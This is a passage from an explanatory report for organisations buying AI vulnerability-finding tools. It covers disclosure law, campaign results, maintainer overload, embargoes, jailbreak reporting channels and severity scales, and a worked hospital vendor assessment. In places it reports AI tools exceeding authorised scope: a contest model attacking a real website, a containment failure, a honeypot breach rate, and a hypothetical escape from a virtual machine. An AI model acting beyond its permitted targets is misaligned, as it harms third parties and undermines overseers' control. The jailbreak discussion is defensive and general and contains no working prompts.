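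The hardest case is when the tool accidentally reaches a third party's system, as happened when a model in Irregular's contest attacked a real website. The buyer should stop the tool at once. Even if the finding is uncertain, the buyer has no permission to confirm the flaw by exploiting it. Because the tool's actions may count as unauthorised access, the buyer should keep the logs, secure any data the tool copied, get legal advice the same day and notify the system's owner. Whoever ran the tool is responsible for making sure the owner receives the notice. If the vendor's staff ran it, the vendor is responsible, but the buyer should ask for proof that the notice arrived.

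### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

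Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An exploit that a tool runs in an authorised test does not qualify, so most findings do not trigger the 24-hour deadline. But a finding can lead a company to evidence of a real attack, which does. For example, a maker of door locks might learn from its tool that a certain message opens the lock, then search old records and discover that burglars sent that message in August. The company would then have 24 hours to send the early warning, so it needs someone who can make that decision at a weekend.

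From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source component, to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too.

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, apply whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. A product's provider must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, often before a patch exists. Finders may not pass unpublished details to organisations or people abroad, except to the product's provider. A buyer who reports a flaw to a Chinese supplier should assume that the Chinese state will soon know of it. A buyer with engineers in China should take legal advice before those engineers' findings go into a foreign tool vendor's database. Both requirements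 are given here as adopted, so the buyer's lawyers should check for amendments.

Contracts can also restrict reporting. Tech Brew reports that members of Project Glasswing first worked under confidentiality agreements, which they had requested themselves, and that Anthropic later loosened the terms so they could share important findings. According to Quartz (2026), US congressman Josh Gottheimer had argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. A buyer should check whether the contract requires it to get the vendor's permission before telling a maintainer about a flaw.

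### What the large campaigns found and fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. By October, more than 33,000 of the flaws had a critical or high rating. The partners' total comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The survey figures don't show how many of the 129,000 vulnerabilities the partners fixed.

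Anthropic publishes more about its open-source work, which covers different software. The figures below, from Anthropic (2026), are for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
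| Acknowledged by maintainers, out of 5,087 reported | 3,635 |
| Patched, out of 5,087 reported | 629 |

The reports and patches here concern the same 680 projects, so they can fairly be compared. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of what they received. They may still patch some of the other 88 per cent, since some reports were only days old. Others may be false alarms, because nobody outside Anthropic had checked the 3,225 sent directly. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers release without an advisory.

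VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 217 fixes out of all 37,966 candidates, and calls the result a staggering failure. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the same 217. But maintainers had not been told about most of the candidates, so they could not have fixed them. The count of 217 also looks too low. VulnCheck took it from the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's own total for the same date is 629, and VulnCheck itself had traced 442 CVE numbers to the company's work. The ledger hides the details of each finding until its disclosure period ends, which may account for part of the difference. VulnCheck is right that repair lags far behind discovery, and Anthropic agrees.

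OpenAI's Linux campaign has caused similar confusion. Its agents examined the kernel in mid-October, starting with the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, which is roughly 7 per cent of the total. They reported 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 and wrote exploits that give full control for 948 of them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has disclosed 304 critical findings to the maintainers, with proposed patches.

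According to Help Net Security's description of OpenAI's write-up, 61 of the 948 Linux kernel flaws had a patch in the main version of Linux when the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days. Another 43 had one in staging, awaiting inclusion. OpenAI's system had written a patch for every flaw, but a patch doesn't protect users until maintainers accept it and users install it. These figures don't support the suggestion in TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, that the work is finished.

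Even the 61 patches may not have resulted from OpenAI's reports. The write-up counts another 299 flaws that people were already reporting and discussing in public, and OpenAI describes the remaining 588 as previously unknown. The three groups add up to exactly the 948 flaws OpenAI could exploit, so it appears that other people had already found the 360 in the first two groups, or 38 per cent of the total.

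Accounts agree that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, but they differ on how many have been fixed. The Indian Express reported in November that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* puts the number fixed at more than 60, while ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*, published a few days later, describes all 81 as patched. Mozilla may have fixed the rest in between, since it had previously fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in a single version of the browser. A buyer who needs certainty can compare the CVE numbers with Mozilla's advisories, and should ask for the same kind of evidence when a vendor claims to have "secured" a product.

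### Overloaded maintainers

For several years, the maintainers of the Linux kernel fixed about 500 CVEs per release. The number passed 1,500 with version 7.2 in 2026, largely because people now use AI to search the code for vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that many of the findings are real but unimportant, often in drivers for obscure hardware, and that some are entirely made up. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, wrote "We are completely overwhelmed" and estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches in one cycle were low-priority changes driven by AI.

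The maintainers have responded by removing old drivers, so they don't have to repair code that hardly anyone uses, and by using AI models to screen incoming patches. These measures may be helping. ITPro reports that on 8 November Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, received lower-quality reports. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects that opt in. VulnCheck reports that curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Curl therefore confirmed 24 per cent of the 25 reports it had assessed, while the security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed.

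Part of the gap arises because the scanner leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The definitions also differ, since Anthropic counts a bug as valid if it is real, even when the project does not consider it a security problem. And curl is only one project. Still, a buyer should ask a vendor how many of its findings the code's maintainers accepted, because the vendor's own true-positive rate may include many reports that a maintainer would close.

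Suppose a project receives 200 valid reports a month and can fix 60. The backlog grows by 140 a month, which leaves 420 reports open after three months. If the maintainers work in order of arrival, report number *N* arrives after *N*/200 months and gets its fix after *N*/60 months, so it waits

*N*/60 − *N*/200 months

The wait reaches 90 days at about report 257, which arrives in the sixth week, so every later report misses a 90-day deadline. If the deadline is 30 days, reports start to miss it after 13 days.

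Sorting reports by severity makes the same backlog much less dangerous. If 20 of each month's 200 reports are critical, the maintainers can fix all 20 and spend the rest of their time on 40 others. After three months the backlog is still 420 reports, but none of them are critical.

False reports add to the backlog. Suppose the maintainers have 800 hours a month, checking a report takes one hour, fixing a flaw takes five, and 300 invalid reports arrive each month along with the 200 valid ones. Checking all 500 leaves 300 hours, enough for 60 fixes. If the senders had removed the invalid reports, the maintainers would have had 600 hours left, enough for 120 fixes, and the backlog after three months would be 240 flaws. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how maintainers can fix more flaws when senders check reports before submitting them.

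OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) has security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Anthropic, which several maintainers asked to slow down in May, tries to agree a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. A buyer can require its vendor to follow both practices and should budget for the work involved, including patches. If the tool finds 50 flaws in one small open-source library, paying someone to write patches may do more good than running the tool again.

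### How long to keep a flaw secret

Overloaded maintainers need more time to patch flaws, which is an argument for longer embargoes, during which everyone who knows of a flaw keeps it secret. In May, Anthropic found that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a 30-day limit leaves little spare time for a project with a backlog. Publishing an unpatched flaw can also do more harm than waiting longer.

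The argument for shorter embargoes is that secrecy fails when other people find the same flaw. The 360 Linux flaws are the best evidence. Another source had reported one of the flaws to the kernel's developers the week before it was posted by mistake in October. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, including Linux.

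Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. VulnCheck counted 2 in September and 1,670 in November, and attributes the increase to delays, which give others more time to find the same vulnerabilities. Such a large increase in two months may also mean that Anthropic had only just started marking duplicates.

People can rediscover an embargoed flaw without AI. In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim reported a Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag, with an embargo until 12 May. On 7 May an outsider unaware of the embargo published a related flaw after reading a public code change, and Kim had to disclose early, before full patches were ready. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* also quotes Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, who was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything a language model had found, and to stop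 using embargoes for such flaws. The developer Greg Dahlman disagreed in part. He argued that a model is unlikely to learn an embargoed flaw from one user and reveal it to another, because embargoes of up to 14 days are much shorter than the time it takes to train a model.

Most of the known rediscoveries came from people who reported what they found. Rediscovery by attackers would be a greater concern, but there is little sign of it so far. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 2 of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic. Its researcher Patrick Garrity, quoted by CyberScoop, saw no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited than others. This offers little reassurance about flaws that are still secret, because a careful attacker may go unnoticed for months.

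If attackers have a 5 per cent chance of finding a given flaw in any month, and the months are independent, their chance of finding it within three months is about 14 per cent. But a shorter disclosure deadline reduces the risk only if the patch arrives sooner. If the finder publishes after a month and no patch exists, every attacker can learn of the flaw at once.

The best arrangement is therefore a short deadline that the finder extends for maintainers who are making progress, and Anthropic's new policy comes close to this. The deadline should be shorter for popular software, which many people search for flaws, than for an obscure program. If the finder has to publish without a patch, the report should include a way for users to protect themselves, though this can disable features they need. Users could block one of the May flaws by disabling two parts of the kernel, but this also disabled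 a common method of encrypting network traffic.

### The store of unpatched findings

Until a discovered flaw is fixed, someone holds a record of it. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini had hundreds of possible kernel bugs that he had not yet validated or reported. He did not want to burden the maintainers with unchecked reports, so he was left with a private list of possible ways into a large share of the world's computers. By November 2026, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings in open-source software, and the company had then reported 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported for lack of capacity.

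A tool vendor's store of findings is smaller, but it may be more useful to a thief who wants to attack a particular customer, because it links each flaw to a named company. The buyer should ask who can read it, which may include the vendor's support staff, outside firms that check findings, and the company that hosts the database. Each of them should have a reason to see that customer's findings, and the vendor should log every time someone opens one. The vendor should restrict exploits more tightly than reports, because a flaw can often be repaired without an exploit.

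The vendor should keep findings only as long as the repair requires. It could delete an exploit once the buyer has installed and tested the patch, and keep a short record of what it found and when. For a flaw in open-source software, it may need to keep the full report until the disclosure period ends. When the vendor deletes a finding from its main database, it should also delete the copies in backups, chat messages and support tickets. The buyer should do the same for copies in its own ticket system.

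To show outsiders that a finding exists without revealing it, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string calculated from the finding's details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the ledger records each hash and whether the company has revealed the finding behind it. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that they have not changed. The dates are less certain, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. A vendor could use this method to let customers and maintainers check its reporting, but it would still have to protect the details.

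If another company acquires the vendor, it may also get the findings. The new owner could be the buyer's competitor, a firm that sells exploits, or a company under a government that demands early access to flaws. The contract should require the vendor to notify the buyer before any transfer and, if the buyer asks, to return the findings and delete its own copies first. The same terms should apply if the vendor goes bankrupt, because an administrator might otherwise sell the database.

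After a breach, everyone affected should assume that the thief can use every unpatched flaw in the vendor's store. The vendor needs to tell its customers within hours which of their findings were exposed, and to warn the maintainers of any other software on the list. An agreed 90-day or 30-day deadline no longer makes sense, and the seven days that Anthropic allows for exploited flaws would be a better starting point. A vendor can meet these terms only if it knows which findings it holds, so during the assessment the buyer should ask it for a complete list of unpatched findings for a test account and the names of everyone who could have read them.

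## Reporting flaws in the tool, misuse and new capabilities

The reports described so far go to whoever maintains the flawed software, but reports about the tool itself go to its vendor, the model's developer or a government.

Safeguard flaws, incidents and new capabilities each call for a different report. If a buyer's tester discovers that an oddly worded request makes the tool write ransomware, that is a flaw in the tool's safeguards. If an employee uses the tool against a competitor, that is an incident, and so is an attack that the tool starts on its own. If the tool escapes from a type of virtual machine that its developer believed it could not escape, the tester has discovered a new capability.

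| Subject of the report | Who usually reports | To whom | How fast | What protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the tool or its safeguards | A researcher or customer | The vendor, and the developer if the model is at fault | At once, though the law rarely sets a deadline | Safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith |
| Misuse or unauthorised action | Whoever notices it first | The people affected, the vendor's customers and sometimes an authority | Within hours or days | Contract terms, and legal protection for some employees |
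| A dangerous new capability | The developer or an outside tester | The developer and possibly a government | Before release if possible | Legal protection for some employees, but little for outsiders |

One event can require all three kinds of report. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a security incident for that company, a containment failure for OpenAI, and a warning to everyone else about what such models could do.

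### Where AI vendors accept reports

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 companies receive reports. Many companies exaggerate their use of AI, so the researchers chose companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for nine AI categories. They then searched the companies' websites, their security.txt files (which give a website's security contact in a standard form) and the main platforms for bug bounties (rewards for reported flaws).

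Researchers found a reporting channel at 168 of 264 companies, or 64 per cent. About 40 per cent of the 264 paid for valid reports, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies offered only an address or similar contact. At the other 96, the researchers could not find even a security email address. Model providers were the least likely to lack a channel, at 8 per cent, compared with 68 per cent of companies that sell data science platforms.

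Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI in their policies. The table shows how many of them accepted or excluded certain kinds of flaw. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
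| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that would be security problems in any software, and many exclude cases in which the model merely produces something it should have refused. Excluding those cases may be reasonable for a shopping assistant, but it leaves out one of the most important failures of a vulnerability-research tool, because refusals help keep malicious users from getting exploits.

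A policy that does not mention AI is harder to interpret. The policy for Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws, yet the company had patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor whether it accepts reports of jailbreaks, since the published policy may not make this clear.

The earliest AI-related change the researchers found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Changes stayed rare until 2023, when seven companies made them. At least 20 companies did so in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025 up to August. Some of these changes added exclusions, so newer policies are not always more open.

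*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) is the same study under a new title. It uses the same data, so it does not cover schemes that developers have opened since the data were collected. The sample also leaves out most small firms that build on someone else's model, and many tool vendors fit that description. A preliminary look suggested that such firms had not yet addressed AI flaws in their policies. The 64 per cent figure may therefore be too high for tool vendors, although security companies are more familiar with disclosure than most.

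### Why jailbreaks fit ordinary disclosure badly

Ordinary disclosure works best when a single developer can fix the flaw and a deadline pushes it to act quickly. But a jailbreak may work on models from several developers, so a researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows researchers to report similar flaws to other companies, though some other schemes are less clear.

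A jailbreak may also be impossible to patch completely. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, explains that no model generalises perfectly from them. Google has excluded jailbreaks from its rewards partly because "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible" (quoted in Piao and colleagues).

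In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both test AI models for such flaws, dispute Google's related claim that repairs require long-term work. They point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. Developers can therefore make jailbreaks much harder to find even if they cannot eliminate them. Repairs may inconvenience ordinary users, as when the new classifier on Fable 5 began to flag harmless coding requests.

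A partial patch makes it hard to choose a deadline. If a researcher publishes after 60 days, attackers may learn a technique that still sometimes works. If the researcher never publishes, the developer has less reason to improve the defence, and customers do not know that it is weak. With an open-weight model, nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to match its disclosure process to the type of flaw. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* classes a flaw as a security vulnerability if it could soon cause concrete harm and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce normally tells the developer about such a flaw first and publishes within 60 days, or later by agreement if the developer is trying to fix it. It may also warn other developers whose models could be affected. For behavioural problems, such as flattery or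 manipulation, it decides case by case, because public knowledge may help people choose a safer product.

Transluce lists universal jailbreaks among its examples of security vulnerabilities, but a universal jailbreak with no feasible fix would not meet its definition of a vulnerability. Transluce could still withhold the details, because its policy makes an exception for information that would mainly help malicious people.

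Developers also need a way to judge which jailbreaks are urgent. With its partners, Anthropic drafted a scale from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can learn the technique

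The developer can raise the resulting level, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have given attackers something new. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The fourth factor, discoverability, can raise a score over time. A technique that only a trusted researcher knows scores zero on this factor, but it gets the full score once it is public. A vendor's severity rating can therefore become outdated even if the tool has not changed.

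Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a commercial reason to grade them low. A shared scale makes the grades easier to compare, but an outsider still has to apply the scale to check them.

### Anthropic's open and closed channels

Anthropic runs an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a closed programme for biological ones. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use the cyber channel without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

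For biological risks, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Accepted researchers receive free access to a model and a set of harmful questions, and can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers. Anthropic grades the answers using an internal scheme. Participants may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

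Barton-Cooper and Gleave list chemical, radiological and nuclear risks under the closed programme, but Anthropic's page describes only biological threats. They also write that a researcher outside the programme has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak. This is slightly too strong, because the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's general bug bounty give an email address for reporting jailbreaks. But those rules also exclude jailbreaks from the bounty's scope, so a researcher cannot be sure that the bounty's safe harbour applies.

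Some of the secrecy is justified, because proof of a biological jailbreak may include instructions that remain dangerous after the developer has repaired the model. That justifies hiding the answers and perhaps the exact prompts, but not the fact that the safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and tell governments and other affected developers earlier. They attribute Anthropic's greater openness about cyber risks to pressure after the US government's order against Fable 5, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

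OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its biological programme is private, and it has doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. OpenAI says its public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks with no demonstrable effect on safety, such as those that only make a model use rude language.

A buyer should find out which reporting channel applies before its staff test the tool. If a tester joins a closed programme, the agreement could stop them from telling the buyer's own security team about a jailbreak that affects the product.

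### Incidents of misuse and unauthorised action

Whoever first notices an incident should stop it and then tell the people who can limit the damage. If an account is stolen, they should tell the vendor, which can revoke access, and also the model's developer if the thief could reach the model directly. If the tool has attacked someone else's system, that system's owner also needs to know.

A buyer may hesitate to report misuse by an employee because the vendor could respond by closing the buyer's account. The contract can reduce this fear by stating that a prompt, honest report is not in itself a ground for termination. The vendor should still be able to suspend the account while it investigates.

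Under California's Senate Bill 53, developers of the most advanced models must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

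Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Those that sign the Code of Practice agree to submit a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These duties fall on model developers, so a vendor that supplies only the harness may have none. But the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour early warning also applies to severe incidents that affect a product's security, so a vendor that sells software in the EU may have to send one and inform affected users. As with the disclosure rules, the buyer's lawyers should check for amendments.

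### Telling governments about new capabilities

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability before release has information that defenders could use. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for passing that information to them, loosely modelled on the disclosure of software flaws. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, report evidence of a capability to a coordinator inside the US government, which selects the important reports. Defenders, including government agencies and companies, then prepare before the public learns of the capability.

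If a finder reported that an unreleased model could break into a type of industrial controller, for instance, the coordinator could tell the agency responsible for the power grid. The agency could use the same model to find weak controllers and have their owners repair them before the model's release. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. They also wanted developers to give outside researchers a way to report capabilities.

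Project Glasswing also gave some defenders early access, but Anthropic chose them rather than a government. A public coordinator might have given less weight to commercial ties when choosing defenders, but it would have needed staff who could judge technical reports quickly.

The law requires only part of what O'Brien and colleagues proposed. When they wrote, a 2023 presidential order required developers of the largest models to give the US government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting a computing-power threshold, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous ability. Neither law creates a network of defenders like the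 one in the proposal.

Other arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026). Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about flaws. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome FLARE-AI but note that it depends on developers choosing to respond.

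The order against Fable 5 shows the problems that can arise without an agreed process for assessing reported jailbreaks. In June Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. CNAS responded by proposing a permanent process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and decide when to allow publication. Anthropic reported only after the suspension had begun that weaker models could produce the same results. Tests on other companies' models might have shown this within days, giving the government better evidence even if it had still decided to act.

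### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A company that never tests for a dangerous ability has nothing to report and no record that a court could use against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone prove negligence. O'Brien and colleagues also recognise that several kinds of finders have reasons to keep information from the government.

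Suppose a test costs a vendor $50,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing something it must report. If a report would cost $500,000 in legal work and lost sales, the expected cost of testing is

$50,000 + 0.2 × $500,000 = $150,000

Skipping the test costs nothing at first, so a vendor that considers only these costs will skip it. If legal protection and confidential handling cut the cost of a report to $100,000, the expected cost of testing falls to $70,000. Testing would then be worthwhile if a customer who brings $100,000 in profit insisted on seeing the results. These invented figures illustrate why a duty to report works better alongside a duty to test and some protection for those who report.

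The EU already requires developers of models with systemic risk both to evaluate their models and to report serious incidents. Avoiding tests is also less safe for a company when outside researchers may find the ability anyway. The objection still applies to small tool vendors, which may have no legal duty to test their harnesses. And a company can meet a duty to test with a weak test that finds nothing.

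O'Brien and colleagues warn that if a reporting duty defines dual-use capabilities vaguely, some companies could report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. Others might report too little if they feared that a report would fall outside the legal protections. A buyer can avoid much of this by naming in its contract the tests, their frequency and the results the vendor must share.

### What a buyer should find

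The vendor should publish an address for security reports and state that it accepts reports about safeguards as well as ordinary software flaws. Many companies put the address in a security.txt file. Anthropic's file, for example, links to a reporting form and a policy, and expires on 31 December 2026. An expired file is a sign that nobody maintains the channel.

**Safe harbour.** About 54 of the 264 companies, or a fifth, offered safe harbour, if the figures from Piao and colleagues apply to all 168 policies they collected. A vendor that does not offer safe harbour may hear of flaws late, because Transluce reserves the right not to warn such companies before it publishes. In its bug bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. A tool vendor's promise does not bind the developer of the model, so a researcher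 who tests the tool's refusals may break the developer's rules and lose an account. The vendor should therefore explain what permission it has obtained from the developer.

A reporting address is of little use if nobody reads the messages, so a vendor should commit to a response time. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used the official safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it could elicit help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Anthropic promises in its bug bounty rules to acknowledge reports within three business days, a reasonable standard for a tool vendor. The buyer can send a genuine question to the vendor's address and see how long a person takes to answer.

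Rewards are useful but need not be part of the minimum. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional flaw in its products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A small vendor cannot match that, but it can answer reports promptly and credit the researcher.

The contract should require the vendor to tell the buyer about incidents that may affect it and about safeguards that have stopped working. For example, if a Friday update disables the block on running exploits against live systems, a buyer who is told that evening can cancel the weekend's scans. Otherwise, the tool may attack working systems for two days before the buyer finds out on Monday.

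The notice should name the affected versions and safeguards, state when the problem began and recommend what to do, without explaining how to exploit it. The vendor may depend on the model's developer for this information, so the buyer should ask whether the developer has agreed to warn the vendor and how soon the vendor must pass the warning on.

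## A worked vendor assessment

The following case shows how a buyer can use the checks described so far to decide on one product. The AI models, their developers, and the developers' published rules and test results are real, and the rest is fictional.

A regional group of five hospitals has a security team of six. In January 2027 it considers buying an AI agent from a vendor with 30 employees. The agent reads source code to find flaws, then attacks running systems to confirm them. It uses GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates High and offers only to approved organisations. The group wants to use the agent on a patient portal that its own staff wrote, and on an internal network that also connects suppliers' software and several thousand medical devices.

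### Preparing the questions

The group first puts its head of security in charge of the purchase. TechRadar's contributor recommends a single owner who can pause or end a tool's access without convening a committee. The head of security also needs a deputy, because the tool may run at night. A clinical engineer lists the devices that no test may touch.

The group then treats code scanning and live testing as separate purchases, so it could reject live testing and still buy the scanner. TechRadar's contributor distinguishes four levels of ability: observing, analysing, recommending and acting. The scanner reads a copy of the code and recommends patches, while the live tester acts on working systems. RockCyber puts any agent that can act on its own in the highest of three risk tiers, which calls for the full set of questions and a quarterly review.

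| What to ask | What document or test answers it | Who can check it independently | Which answer stops the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which model and version does the product use, and what capability level has the developer declared? | A signed statement from the vendor and the developer's system card | OpenAI | The vendor will not name the model |
| 2. What can the shipped product do? | An outside test of the same version, and a pilot on an isolated copy | The testing firm or the hospitals | The vendor has no outside test and refuses a pilot |
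| 3. May the vendor offer the model to customers through this product? | An approval that names the product | OpenAI | The approval covers only the vendor's own work |
| 4. Who can log in, including the vendor's staff and contractors? | A list of accounts, and a test in which the hospitals close one | An auditor for the list, the hospitals for the test | The vendor cannot cut off a single user |
| 5. What keeps the tool on authorised targets? | An attempt to reach a forbidden address from the tool's environment | The hospitals' network staff | Only the prompt limits the targets |
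| 6. Does the tool wait for approval before risky steps? | An approval request that staff leave unanswered | The hospitals | The tool goes ahead |
| 7. How quickly can someone stop a run? | A timed drill at night | The hospitals | Nobody can stop a run outside office hours |
| 8. What do the vendor and developer keep, and for how long? | Contract terms and a diagram of where data goes | OpenAI for its own records, an auditor for the vendor's | Either company may train models on the hospitals' data |
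| 9. Who can read unpatched findings? | A full list of findings for a test account, with a record of who opened them | An auditor, or the hospitals by comparing the list with the pilot's results | The vendor cannot produce the list, or reserves the right to sell findings |
| 10. Who reports flaws in other people's products? | A written process, a named person and examples of past reports | Maintainers who received those reports | Nobody has both the duty and the right to report |
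| 11. How soon will the vendor report incidents and failed safeguards? | A contract term, and a test message to its security address | The hospitals | The vendor accepts no deadline |
| 12. What happens if the model becomes unavailable? | An export of all findings and a test of the replacement model | The hospitals | None, because the hospitals can prepare for this |

### From the answers to a decision

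The vendor names the model, and OpenAI's published classification confirms the High rating. That rating means someone who stole access to the product could do serious damage. The group can still buy it, but wants evidence for more of the vendor's other answers.

The vendor sends two results to show what the product can do. One is a CyberGym score, which measures how well the model reproduces known flaws, and the other is an outside firm's test of last year's version. Neither covers attacks by the current product, so the group runs a pilot. The group runs the tool 20 times on an isolated copy of the portal and its network, with a decoy server just outside the authorised scope.

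The tool never touches the decoy in 20 runs, but this is weak evidence that it will stay in scope. A tool with the 5.51 per cent breach rate that GPT-5.6 Cyber showed on OpenAI's honeypot test would have about a 32 per cent chance of 20 clean runs (0.9449^20). The group gives more weight to its firewall test, in which network staff try to reach the payroll company's server from the tool's environment and fail.

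The vendor first sends its confirmation of Daybreak Red access as proof of approval. That confirmation covers only the vendor's own researchers, so on this evidence alone the group would have to stop. Two days later the vendor finds the right document, an agreement under OpenAI's partner programme that names the product, and OpenAI confirms the agreement.

Two more tests reveal faults. An account that the hospitals closed in the morning keeps working until evening because its open session has not expired. The vendor's list of unpatched findings also omits two findings that support staff had copied into tickets. The vendor fixes both faults, and the group repeats the tests.

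The group declines the product as offered because of how the vendor handles disclosure. The vendor does not report findings to other companies and leaves this to its customers, but its standard contract makes all findings confidential and forbids customers to share them. If the tool found a flaw in an infusion pump, neither the vendor nor the hospitals could warn the pump's maker.

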